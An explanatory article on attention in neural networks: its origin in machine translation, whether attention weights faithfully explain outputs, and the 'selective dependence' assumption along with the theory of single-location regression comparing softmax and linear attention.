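# Attention as an explanation: the assumption that an output depends on a small, unknown part of the input

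## How attention selects parts of an input

Attention is a deep learning technique in which a neural network computes, for each output, a weight for every part of its input and combines the parts in proportion to their weights. The parts can be the words of a sentence, the patches of an image, or the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a language model reads. The attention weights are never negative and sum to one. Attention became known through machine translation in 2014 and is now the central operation of the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Because the weights are available for every input and easy to plot, people also read them as a record of what the network based its output on.

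### One vector for a whole sentence

Neural translation in 2014 relied on a pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, built both from recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. The encoder reads the source sentence and condenses it into a single vector of fixed length. The decoder starts from that vector and produces the translation word by word, taking in the words it has already produced at each step. Training adjusts the two networks together to make correct translations more probable. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained a large version that represented each sentence with 8,000 numbers, regardless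 of its length.

That fixed size looked like a bottleneck. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer. Their "most obvious" explanation was that the vector was too small to hold a long and complicated sentence, so the network had to drop some of the content to keep the rest. Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014), in *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, put the limit at roughly 20 words, and got around it by cutting long sentences into short clauses and translating those.

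However, the evidence for a shortage of capacity was weaker than it looked. Cho and colleagues had trained only on sentence pairs of at most 30 words, so a 50-word sentence was longer than any in the training data and also contained more information to store. Sutskever and colleagues then had no trouble with long sentences once they reversed the order of the source words. Reversal places the first source words close to the first words of the translation, which makes the connection between them easier to learn. Since it adds no capacity, at least part of the difficulty must have come from training. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) presented the bottleneck as a conjecture and attention as the way around it.

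Yoshua Bengio and Dzmitry Bahdanau later described where the idea came from, in accounts published by Turing Post. Bengio compared the older design to reading a whole book in French and then writing the English version from memory. Human translators look back at the source and choose each word by attending to one or a few source words in context. Bahdanau, who had joined Bengio's laboratory as an intern, remembered translation exercises from learning English at school, in which the eyes move back and forth between the two texts. His first working version moved a cursor through the source sentence at a preset pace. In a better version, the decoder learned where to put the cursor. He named the result RNNSearch, and Bengio contributed the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

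### Scores, weights and the context vector

Bahdanau and colleagues kept one vector, called an annotation, for each source word. Two recurrent networks read the sentence, one from left to right and the other from right to left, and the annotation $h_j$ of word *j* joins their two hidden states at that word. Each state contains information about the words its network has read so far, so $h_j$ contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong emphasis on the words around position *j*. A weight on $h_j$ is therefore a weight on word *j* together with its surroundings, which matters when interpreting it as a weight on the word alone.

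Before the decoder produces output word *i*, its hidden state is $s_{i-1}$. A small network *a* compares this state with every annotation and returns a score for each:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j)$$

A high score means that the input around position *j* is a good match for the output word now due. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

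The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Last comes the context vector, the weighted sum of the annotations:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The decoder combines $c_i$ with its previous state and the previous output word to compute probabilities for the next word. It repeats the whole procedure for each word, so the weights change from one output word to the next. If every $c_i$ is replaced with the final state of the left-to-right encoder, the model becomes the plain encoder-decoder.

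Suppose a network is translating "the black cat" into French and is about to produce *chat*. Real annotations in this model had 2,000 numbers each, but this example uses two. The annotations and scores below are invented, and the other columns are calculated with the formulas.

| Segment | Annotation | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight × annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (0.042, 0) |
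| black | (0, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 0.228) |
| cat | (4, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (3.376, 0.844) |

The exponentials add up to about 23.8, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. Adding up the last column gives a context vector of about (3.42, 1.07), which is close to the annotation of "cat" but includes small contributions from the other two.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. "Cat" scores two points more than "black", so its weight is e², or about 7.4, times as large, and adding ten to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged. No weight is ever exactly zero. An annotation's contribution to the context vector depends on its values as well as its weight. If the annotation of "the" were (100, 0) and its weight stayed at 0.042, it would add 4.2 to the first number of the context vector, more than "cat" adds.

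The training data contain only pairs of sentences, not the alignment, which is the correspondence between source words and output words. But every step from scores to context vector is smooth, so backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an output error back to the parameters that caused it, trains the scoring network along with everything else. In Turing Post, Bengio described a "total budget of attention" that the network can split across all positions and that mostly ends up in one or two places after training.

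### Soft and hard attention

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the mechanism from translation to image captioning. An image-recognition network turned each picture into a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 segments with one annotation each, and a recurrent decoder wrote the caption one word at a time. The scores and the softmax worked as before, but they introduced two ways to interpret a weight and built a version of the model for each.

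The weight of a location can be read as the probability that it is the right place to look when producing the next word. Hard attention follows this reading by drawing one location at random, according to the weights, and passing on only that location's annotation. The weight can also be read as the location's share in a blend. Soft attention passes on this blend, the weighted sum of all the annotations, as Bahdanau and colleagues had done.

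In the table above, a decoder with hard attention would receive (4, 1) in 84.4 percent of draws, (0, 2) in 11.4 percent and (1, 0) in 4.2 percent. The average over many draws is (3.42, 1.07), which is exactly the soft context vector. Bahdanau and colleagues had already called their context vector an "expected annotation" for this reason, and *Structured Attention Networks* (Kim, Denton and colleagues, 2017) generalized the idea by treating attention as an expectation over a hidden choice of position. In any single step, though, a hard network uses one annotation, while a soft network uses a mixture of all three that matches none of them. A soft weight of 0.844 on "cat" therefore does not mean an 84 percent chance that the network used "cat" alone. Soft attention became the usual choice largely because ordinary backpropagation can train it, whereas the random draw in hard attention requires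 other methods.

Even hard attention does not confine the decoder to the chosen segment. Xu and colleagues set the decoder's first state from the average of all 196 annotations, so the decoder had some information about the whole image before it selected any part. Similarly, the translation model's decoder started from the state of the right-to-left encoder after that encoder had read the full sentence. In both models, the decoder's state also carries information from earlier context vectors. The soft captioning model multiplies the whole blend by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the decoder's state. When the gate is near 0, the context vector brings almost nothing from the image into that step, but the weights still sum to one and a plot of them looks no different.

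### Self-attention in transformers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, a translation model that replaces recurrent networks with attention and small networks that process each position separately. For every token, the model computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension to keep the scores moderate. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output for the token is the weighted sum of the values. (In the 2014 model, the decoder state served as the query, and each annotation as both key and value.) In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, so each token gathers information from the others. One such computation is called an attention head. The original transformer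 had six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder, and each layer ran eight heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The encoder alone therefore produces 48 tables of weights for a single sentence, whereas the 2014 model produced one table per translation. From the second layer on, the vectors that a head combines are already mixtures of several tokens. Each layer also adds its result to the vector it received, so information can bypass the weights. In the decoder's self-attention, as in language models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

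### Plots read as explanations

Researchers began interpreting the weights slightly before the name "attention" was in use. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) trained a network to produce handwriting from typed text. The pen trace was on average 25 times as long as the text, and nobody knew in advance which part of it belonged to which letter. Graves gave the network a "soft window", a weighting over the letters that could only slide forward along the text. He plotted the weights as a bright line across letters and pen positions, and wrote that a weight could be "loosely interpreted as the network's belief" about which letter it was writing. Later papers tended to leave out the word "loosely".

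Bahdanau and colleagues removed the restriction to forward movement, which would have severely limited translation, where word order changes between languages. They printed their weights as grids, with the source words along one side, the translation along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. They recommended the grids as "an intuitive way to inspect" the alignment, and said they also showed which source positions the model treated as more important for a given output word. A bilingual reader can check the alignment by comparing the two sentences, but importance is a fact about the model, which the reader cannot check by looking.

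The second use soon became the main one. Xu and colleagues enlarged their 14-by-14 grids of weights to the size of the photograph, smoothed them, and laid them over the image as heat maps. They presented the maps as showing what the model "sees" and as "an extra layer of interpretability", and used them to get an idea of why the model had produced wrong captions. Vaswani and colleagues were more guarded, listing interpretability as a possible side benefit of self-attention. They printed a few plots in an appendix, all from the fifth of the six encoder layers, in which some heads seemed to follow grammatical links such as the one between a pronoun and its noun. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, still counts "some interpretability" among the advantages of the weights.

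As evidence, the translation and captioning papers mostly reported that their alignments agreed with human intuition. Neither paper altered or removed the attended segment to see whether the output would change. Agreement with intuition makes an explanation plausible but does not make it faithful, that is, a correct report of what the output depended on.

The appeal of attention plots also rests on a belief about the tasks. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) call this belief the key idea behind attention: "The output depends only on a small (but unknown) segment of the input." They consider it mostly true of captioning and translation. They say that people use the attended segment to peek into a network's "reasoning", but that the soundness of this practice is debatable.

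The assumption, called selective dependence here, is a claim about tasks. The three formulas don't enforce it. A softmax can give each of 196 locations a weight of about 0.005, and ordinary training rewards the correct output wherever the weights fall. Reading the weights as an explanation requires two further assumptions, neither of which follows from the structure of the task: that the trained network uses the part of the input that determines the correct answer, and that its weights show which part it used.

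## What it means for an output to depend on a small unknown segment

Selective dependence is easiest to define for classification, where the output is a single label. Pandey and colleagues divide an input into *m* segments, each a list of *d* numbers. One of them, the foreground segment, fixes the correct label, and the other *m* − 1 are background segments:

$$L(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_m) = g^*(x_{i^*})$$

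Here *L* is the true labelling rule, $i^*$ is the position of the foreground segment, and $g^*$ maps that segment to one of *k* classes. The training data include each input's label but not $i^*$. Pandey and colleagues call this task selective dependence classification.

They also give a procedure for generating the data. It uses a probability distribution $D_0$ for background segments and one distribution for each class, $D_1$ to $D_k$. For each example, it picks a position $i^*$ and a label $y$ at random. It fills position $i^*$ with a draw from $D_y$ and every other position with an independent draw from $D_0$, then returns the segments and the label but not the position. In one version, each input is a mosaic of nine small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten classes. One photograph shows a car, a plane or a bird, and its class is the label. The other eight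 come from the remaining seven classes, such as frogs and ships.

Because the procedure picks the label before the segment, the equation holds exactly only if the class distributions do not overlap. If the same picture could come from both $D_1$ and $D_2$, no function of the picture would always return the right label. Pandey and colleagues call the task "cartoon-like", since the patches of a real photograph are not independent and its label seldom depends on one patch alone. They defend it as the right tool for studying how the parts of an attention mechanism work. One practical advantage is that whoever generates the data knows the correct segment for every example.

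Two related definitions are less rigid. *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023) treats the position of the relevant segment as random. A softmax over segment scores gives the probability that each segment is the relevant one, and the label depends only on the chosen segment. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a wider family, in which a hidden variable picks the part of the input, or the mixture of parts, that generates the output. The choice can also depend on a query. This is necessary in translation, because one source sentence yields many output words and each may have a different foreground segment.

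### A position that moves

The assumption combines four conditions. First, the output depends only on the foreground segment, so exchanging one background segment for another leaves the output unchanged. Second, the foreground segment is small, although nobody has set a threshold. Its share of the input depends on how the input is divided, and can be a ninth of a mosaic or about half a percent of a photograph cut into 196 patches. Third, the segment's position is unknown, meaning that the training data don't include it. Fourth, the position varies from one input to the next.

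Selective dependence differs from sparse regression, an older problem in statistics, because the part that matters can change position from one input to the next. In sparse regression, the output is a weighted sum of many variables, and almost all of the weights are zero. Nobody knows in advance which variables matter, but the same few matter every time. A clinic might find that the same three of a thousand measurements predict blood pressure in every patient. The lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, can therefore identify the relevant variables once for all inputs. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) describes its version of selective dependence as "sparse, but with a random support", where the support is the set of variables that matter.

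Suppose an input consists of ten independent numbers with mean zero and equal variance, and the output is a copy of one of them. If the output is always the fourth number, linear regression gives that position a coefficient of 1 and the others 0, and makes no errors. If each position is equally likely to be copied for each input, the best fixed coefficients are 1/10 everywhere. The prediction is then the average of the ten numbers, which accounts for 10 percent of the variance in the output, or 1 percent if there are a hundred numbers. Marion and colleagues proved that in their task, the best linear predictor likewise becomes no better than always predicting zero as inputs get longer.

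In this example, nothing in the input indicates which number to copy, so no method could do better than 10 percent. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, derive the same limit for a task in which the relevant position is independent of what the segments contain. When the relevant segment moves, something in the input must therefore mark it. In one experiment in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), the position changed with every sequence, and each token carried an extra number that was 1 for the relevant token. With such a flag in the ten-number example, a method that finds the flag and copies the number beside it makes no errors. Linear regression stays at 10 percent because it can add flags and numbers but cannot use a flag to select a number. In the mosaics, the marker is the difference between the foreground and background classes.

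### Sufficient and necessary segments

An output can depend on a segment in two senses. The segment is sufficient if replacing everything else leaves the output unchanged, and necessary if replacing only the segment changes the output. In the mosaics, the foreground photograph is both. Swapping the eight background photographs for similar ones leaves the label "plane" unchanged, while swapping the plane for a car changes it.

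*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity exactly for a model *f* and an input *x*. Let $f_S(x)$ be the average output when the parts in a set *S* keep their values and the rest take random values from some reference distribution. *S* is sufficient, within a tolerance ε, if $f_S(x)$ is within ε of $f(x)$. It is necessary if randomizing *S* alone brings the average output within ε of the average when every part is random. This test of necessity is stricter than the everyday one above because the parts outside *S* must be uninformative.

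Whether a segment is sufficient depends on what can replace the rest of the input. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), a sufficient reason must preserve the decision whatever the other features are, and no smaller part of it may do the same. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), a set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier's confidence stays above a threshold when all the other pixels are masked. One enthusiastic sentence from a film review could easily pass the masking test but would fail the stricter one, because the rest of the review might have been scathing.

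One decision can have several sufficient sets. In a beer review from *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020), "tastes" and "good" together suffice for the model's prediction, and so do "tastes" and "refreshing". If there are no others, "tastes" is necessary, while "good" and "refreshing" can replace each other. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) treats a pair like "good" and "refreshing" as a necessary reason in its own right, because removing both words changes the decision but removing only one does not.

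For text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two ideas into scores. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class after reading the full text *x*, and let *r* be a snippet of that text:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r) \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

The names are easy to misread: a low sufficiency score means the snippet is sufficient, while a high comprehensiveness score means the model becomes much less confident without it. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a whole review, 0.93 for one sentence of it, and 0.94 for the review without that sentence. The sufficiency score is 0.02 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.01, so the sentence is sufficient but far from necessary.

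### Which kind of segment, or whether there is one

Multiple instance learning looks much like selective dependence. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, define it for a "bag" of instances, each with a hidden label $y_k$ of 0 or 1. The bag's label is the largest of them:

$$Y = \max_k y_k$$

A tissue slide, for instance, is positive if at least one of its patches contains a tumour. The training data has labels only for whole slides, and the few patches that matter differ from slide to slide. Ilse and colleagues used attention to combine the instances (here, the patches) and proposed the attention weights as a guide to the "key instances" that trigger the label.

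Pandey and colleagues nevertheless consider this the wrong problem for studying attention. The task in multiple instance learning is to determine whether a foreground segment is present, whereas in selective dependence classification the segment is assumed to be present and the task is to determine its class.

One patch with a tumour is enough to make a slide positive, but a negative label depends on the whole slide, since any patch could have contained a tumour. The assumption therefore holds only for positive labels. Attention weights still sum to one on a healthy slide, and a heat map of them can have a brightest patch even though there is no key instance to find. Ilse and colleagues accordingly hoped for high weights on key instances in positive bags. The search procedure in *What made you do this?* (2018) handles a similar problem by returning no sufficient subset if the model would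 reach the same decision for an average input, because it is hard to say which part of an input is responsible for a default.

Theoretical work on attention includes both kinds of task. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) study examples that either contain a weak signal in a few random positions or consist entirely of noise. The task is to detect whether the signal is present, wherever it appears, as when a radiologist looks for a lesion in a scan.

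The contrast is sharpest for the standard binary form, which *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) still uses. *CAR-MIL* (2026) allows any number of classes for a bag, which is closer to selective dependence classification. Other variants are further from it, such as the rules covered in *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020), under which a bag is positive only if it contains several kinds of instance, or enough of one kind. The paper's example is a score for gut biopsies that requires white blood cells to have invaded more than half of the crypts (small pits in the gut lining), which no single patch can establish.

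### Claims about the task, the model and the weights

Selective dependence and the two further assumptions behind reading an attention plot as an explanation amount to three claims:

- **Task:** the correct output depends on a small segment of the input.
- **Model:** the trained model's output depends on that same segment.
- **Weights:** the attention weights report which segment the model's output depended on.

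Tests for sufficient and necessary segments can address the claim about the task when applied to the true labelling rule, and the claim about the model when applied to the trained network. Addressing the claim about the attention weights also requires comparing those weights with the results of the tests on the network.

The structure of the task does not determine which parts of the input the model uses. A network could classify every mosaic correctly by searching all nine photographs for cars and birds and outputting "plane" when it finds neither. If a frog replaced the plane in a mosaic, the output would still be "plane". Test accuracy cannot reveal this, because every test mosaic without a car or a bird contains a plane. Ordinary photographs offer easier shortcuts, since their backgrounds are not independent of their labels. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand in pastures,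 grass predicts "cow" almost as well as the animal does.

The weights also don't have to match what the model uses. Each annotation mixes in information from the surrounding words, so an encoder might copy the content of "terrible" into the annotation of the full stop at the end of a review. A classifier that puts all its weight on the full stop would then still change its output if "terrible" became "wonderful", but a plot of the weights would highlight only the full stop. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this mixing is probably why attention weights do not, in general, explain predictions faithfully.

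Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) with faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output). A heat map that highlights the grass around a cow may be faithful but implausible, and a developer would want to see it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that a model may solve a problem by a valid method that makes little sense to people.

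Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked, so helping users is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any other kind.

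They propose treating a heat map as a testable claim, for example by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. They also object to classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation simplifies the model, and a determined critic will always find inputs where it doesn't match the model's behavior. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

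Comparing the weights with the true foreground segment measures whether they agree with the task, not whether the output depends on that segment. Vashisht and Ramaswamy sorted mosaics by the weight on the foreground segment and by the probability the model gave the correct label, and either could be high while the other was low. If the network that works by elimination put all its weight on the plane, it would get a perfect score even though its output did not depend on the plane.

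### Hard cases

**An object in clutter.** A dog on a crowded sofa is close to what the definition describes, but the dog covers several patches. The head alone may be enough for the label "dog", and so may the body, in which case neither is necessary. Treating the whole dog as the segment removes this problem, but the network's grid doesn't follow the dog's outline. The photograph also contains cushions and a lamp, and nothing in the pixels makes the dog the foreground. A classification task has to define which kinds of object count. In captioning, the foreground segment depends on the word being generated, so it changes as the sentence proceeds.

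Suppose a review praises a film five times. Each piece of praise may be sufficient for the label "positive", but none is necessary. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes this kind of repetition as common in film reviews. There is no unique $i^*$, and erasing the sentences one at a time makes all five look unimportant. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem with duplicated components inside a network, where removing either component has little effect but removing both has a large one.

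Repetition also causes problems for sufficiency tests. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example in which the word "amazing" occurs twice. Either occurrence passes as a minimal sufficient subset, but the second passes because of how the test eliminates words and does not reflect how the model reached its decision. A segment can therefore be sufficient even if the model did not use it.

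In the phrase "not good", both words are necessary for a negative verdict and neither is sufficient. The assumption therefore holds only if a segment can be a phrase, and even then it may fail when other words separate the two, as in "is not, whatever the posters promise, good". An attention model can account for both words by carrying "not" into the annotation of "good". Its largest weight may then fall on "good" even though it correctly outputs "negative", which will puzzle a reader who takes the plot to be about single words. Heat maps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify and which fails here.

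The parity of a row of bits is 1 if the row contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit flips the output, so every bit is necessary. No smaller part of the row is sufficient, because with one random bit missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Parity also reveals a loophole in the formula. The row (1, 0, 1, 1) has parity 1, so one could point to any of its ones and say that the output equals that bit. The same trick works for every row that contains both a 0 and a 1. But one has to count the ones to know which bit to point to, so choosing $i^*$ already requires computing the parity. The definition is therefore informative only if it limits how $i^*$ is chosen. Pandey and colleagues' procedure limits this by picking the position without regard to the label. Vashisht and Ramaswamy score each segment separately and then compare the scores. In a row of fixed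 length, the chance of choosing a 1 then rises or falls steadily with the number of ones, or stays level at the extremes, whereas parity flips with each additional one.

A function that returns the largest number in a list outputs 9 for (3, 9, 4). Changing the 4 to 5 doesn't affect the output, but changing it to 12 makes the output 12. The 9 is therefore sufficient to determine the output only if no other number is larger. The output is a copy of one entry, but which entry is copied depends on the whole list.

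This cannot happen in the mosaics, because one background photograph is as irrelevant as another. But Duranthon and colleagues include such a case in their theory. In one version of their task, the relevant token is the one that scores highest in a hidden direction, so every token takes part in the comparison. Softmax attention makes the same kind of comparison. If a model put all its weight on the 9 and copied it, the plot would correctly identify the source of the output, but it would not show that the output also depended on the 4 being smaller than 9.

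## Why attention suits tasks that have this structure

Under selective dependence, a learner must find the relevant segment and read the output from it. Marion and colleagues designed a task called single-location regression to study both problems in a setting simple enough for proofs, and Duranthon and colleagues extended it to sequences of varying length. A single softmax attention layer can make the best possible predictions on this task. When it does, each attention weight equals the probability that its token is the relevant one.

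### Single-location regression

An input is a sequence of *L* tokens, $x_1$ to $x_L$, each a list of *d* numbers. The relevant position $i^*$ is random and hidden. Apart from some noise, the output is

$$y = x_{i^*} \cdot v^*$$

where $v^*$ is a direction that stays the same for every input but that the learner has to discover. Every token has a value, $z_i = x_i \cdot v^*$, and the output is the value of the relevant token. A second hidden direction, $k^*$, marks that token. The projection $\chi_i = x_i \cdot k^*$ (up to a scaling factor) is the token's score, and the relevant token tends to have a higher score than the others. With a suitable choice of variance, all tokens have the same squared length on average, so a learner cannot find the relevant one by its size.

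Marion and colleagues took the idea from language. In their example, the task is to judge the sentiment of the second of two sentences, such as the answer to a question. The text might be "Did you hate the hotel? The room was lovely." $k^*$ would stand for "expresses a sentiment and belongs to the second sentence", and $v^*$ for positive versus negative sentiment. "Hate" has a strongly negative value but a low score, so it should not affect the output.

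Linear regression fails here, as it did in the example of copying one of ten numbers, because its coefficients are fixed for each position and it cannot use the scores to select a value. In the experiments by Marion and colleagues, every position is equally likely to hold the relevant token, whose value has half the variance of the others. Under these conditions, their formula implies that the best linear predictor explains about 5 percent of the variance in the noise-free output for 10 tokens and 0.5 percent for 100. Its predictions shrink towards zero, the average output and therefore the best constant guess.

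### From scores to probabilities

Suppose for now that the learner knows both directions. In one version of the task, the relevant token's score follows a normal distribution with mean *c* and variance 1, while the other scores have mean 0 and the same variance. A score of χ is then more likely to come from a relevant token than from an irrelevant one by the factor

$$\frac{\exp(-(\chi - c)^2/2)}{\exp(-\chi^2/2)} = \exp(c\chi - c^2/2)$$

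Now compare two hypotheses, that token *i* is the relevant one and that token *j* is. The remaining tokens are irrelevant under both, and since the tokens are independent, their contributions cancel. If all positions were equally likely to begin with, the odds are

$$\frac{P(i^* = i \mid x)}{P(i^* = j \mid x)} = \exp(c(\chi_i - \chi_j))$$

Only one set of probabilities has these odds and sums to one:

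$$P(i^* = i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(c\chi_i)}{\sum_j \exp(c\chi_j)}$$

This is the softmax of the scores multiplied by *c*. Statisticians call it the posterior over positions, meaning the probabilities after seeing the input. Duranthon and colleagues also study a version in which the relevant token is drawn at random with exactly these probabilities. As *c* grows, that version approaches one in which the token with the highest score is always the relevant one, as in a function that returns the largest number in a list.

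For squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i P(i^* = i \mid x)\, z_i$$

An attention layer with a key direction *k* and a value direction *v* weights the projections on *v* by the softmax of the projections on *k*. Setting $k = ck^*$ and $v = v^*$ gives the formula above exactly. Duranthon and colleagues conclude that the layer reaches the Bayes error, the lowest error any method could achieve. Their layer has no query that varies with the input, and it corresponds to what a standard attention layer computes for the extra token that text classifiers often add to collect information about a sentence.

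The following example has three tokens and *c* = 1.

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 | −1 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The prediction is 0.73, although the correct output must be one of the token values, 1, −1 or 0.5. This compromise has an expected squared error of 0.38, lower than the 0.45 from always answering 1, the value of the first token.

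The weight of 0.79 is the probability that its token is the relevant one. Among many tokens with that weight, 79 percent would be relevant. The weights also describe the layer's behavior. If the second token's value rises by 1 while its score stays the same, the prediction rises by 0.11. At the optimum of this task, the weights correctly describe both where the answer probably lies and how strongly the prediction depends on each value.

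These are probabilities before the answer is known. If the correct output is 0.5 and there is no noise, the third token must have been the relevant one, despite its weight of 0.11. Deng and colleagues use the extra information from the correct output in training. A separate network receives both the input and the correct output, and its better-informed estimate of the alignment helps train the attention that has to work without the output.

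Using a softmax does not guarantee that the weights are correct probabilities. *Attention* (2023) interprets transformer attention as an average over hidden links between tokens, using the fact that a posterior is always the softmax of the logarithms of the joint probabilities. Because this is true of any posterior, it does not show that the scores in a trained network are the right logarithms. In single-location regression, the derivation can show this because it starts from a known process that generates the data.

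### Softmax and linear attention

Even the best possible predictor can be poor. If the scores carry no information about the relevant position, every token gets a weight of 1/*L* and the error is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}[1/L]$$

where always answering zero has an error of 1 and the average runs over the lengths of the sequences. The equal weights are still correct, since each token really does have a chance of 1/*L* of being the relevant one.

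Theorists often replace softmax with linear attention, which is easier to analyze. In the version that Duranthon and colleagues use, a token's weight is one plus its score, so weights can be negative and need not sum to one. This difference matters even when nothing marks the relevant token, if sequences vary in length. When sequences of one, two and three tokens are equally common, softmax has an error of 0.39 and linear attention 0.5. Softmax does better because it divides by the actual number of tokens, whereas linear attention has to use one multiplier for all lengths.

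With a clear marker, the gap is much larger. For ten tokens, when the relevant token's score is on average five standard deviations above the rest, the formula for linear attention gives an error of 0.28, while the softmax error is below 0.01. As this distance grows, the softmax error falls exponentially, but the linear error falls only in inverse proportion to the square of the distance. When the highest score determines which token is relevant, softmax with a very large *c* makes no errors. Linear attention then has an error of 0.66 for 10 tokens and 0.93 for 100, so on long sequences it is again little better than a constant guess.

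Duranthon and colleagues also tested two functions between these extremes. An S-shaped function applied to each score separately performed worse when sequence lengths varied. A function that normalized its weights but grew more slowly than the exponential fell further behind softmax as sequences got longer, because the many irrelevant tokens together kept too much weight. Both the exponential and the division by the total therefore contribute to the result.

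Barnfield and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their detection task, in which a few tokens carry a weak signal or none do. For long sequences of $L$ tokens, attention can in principle detect the signal without error once its strength exceeds $\sqrt{2 \log L}$, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The linear classifiers they studied need a strength that grows faster than $\sqrt{L}$. For 10,000 tokens, $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ is about 4.3 and $\sqrt{L}$ is 100. Replacing softmax with an S-shaped function of each score brings back the $\sqrt{L}$ requirement.

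This seems to conflict with the original paper on single-location regression, where Marion and colleagues replaced softmax with such a function to simplify the proofs and still got nearly optimal predictions. But their task is easy because the marker grows with the dimension of the tokens, and their result requires that dimension to be much larger than the number of tokens. The relevant token therefore stands out even without normalization. The resulting weights range from −1 to 1 and do not sum to one, so they cannot be probabilities. Reversing the signs of both learned directions also leaves every prediction unchanged but turns a large positive weight on the relevant token into a large negative one. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that the weights have a probabilistic meaning.

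### Learning the two directions

The optimal layer uses the true directions, but a real learner has to estimate them from limited examples. Duranthon and colleagues calculated the resulting error for large problems in which the number of examples is a fixed multiple of the token dimension. They used the replica method from statistical physics, which is standard but not rigorous. Its predictions agreed closely with simulations that started from random parameters. Softmax was no longer optimal, but it beat linear attention in every setting they tested, and the gap between its error and the best achievable error shrank as the number of examples grew.

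Estimation errors affect the weights as well as the predictions. Suppose training finds the right key direction but makes the key vector twice as long as it should be. In the table above, the first token's weight then rises from 0.79 to 0.96. The tokens are still ranked correctly, but the first token's weight is too high, and anyone who took it for a probability would be misled.

Some of the difficulty is computational. When the labels contain no noise, slightly more than one example per dimension is enough in principle for very accurate predictions. But in a range above that point, the best methods known in a broad class get stuck at a worse solution if they start with no information about the answer. This range is wider for longer sequences and narrower for stronger markers. Duranthon and colleagues suggest that sparsity causes the difficulty, as in other problems where a learner must find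 a few relevant variables among many.

Marion and colleagues proved that gradient descent can find both directions under restrictive conditions. The proof uses the exact average error over all possible data instead of a sample. It also assumes that the key direction starts perpendicular to $v^*$, that the value direction starts perpendicular to $k^*$, and that the two start perpendicular to each other. Nobody could choose such a starting point without already knowing $k^*$ and $v^*$, although random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In their experiments, Marion and colleagues also trained successfully from random starting points when they gradually made the weights less sensitive to the scores. Training with a fixed sensitivity did not succeed consistently.

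There is still no complete proof for softmax. Duranthon and colleagues found that the error can have other minima, where the two roles are swapped, so that the layer's key aligns with $v^*$ and its value direction with $k^*$. A layer stuck there would score tokens by their values. These minima have a higher error than the correct solution, and in the simulations, training from random starts did not end in them, but no theorem rules this out.

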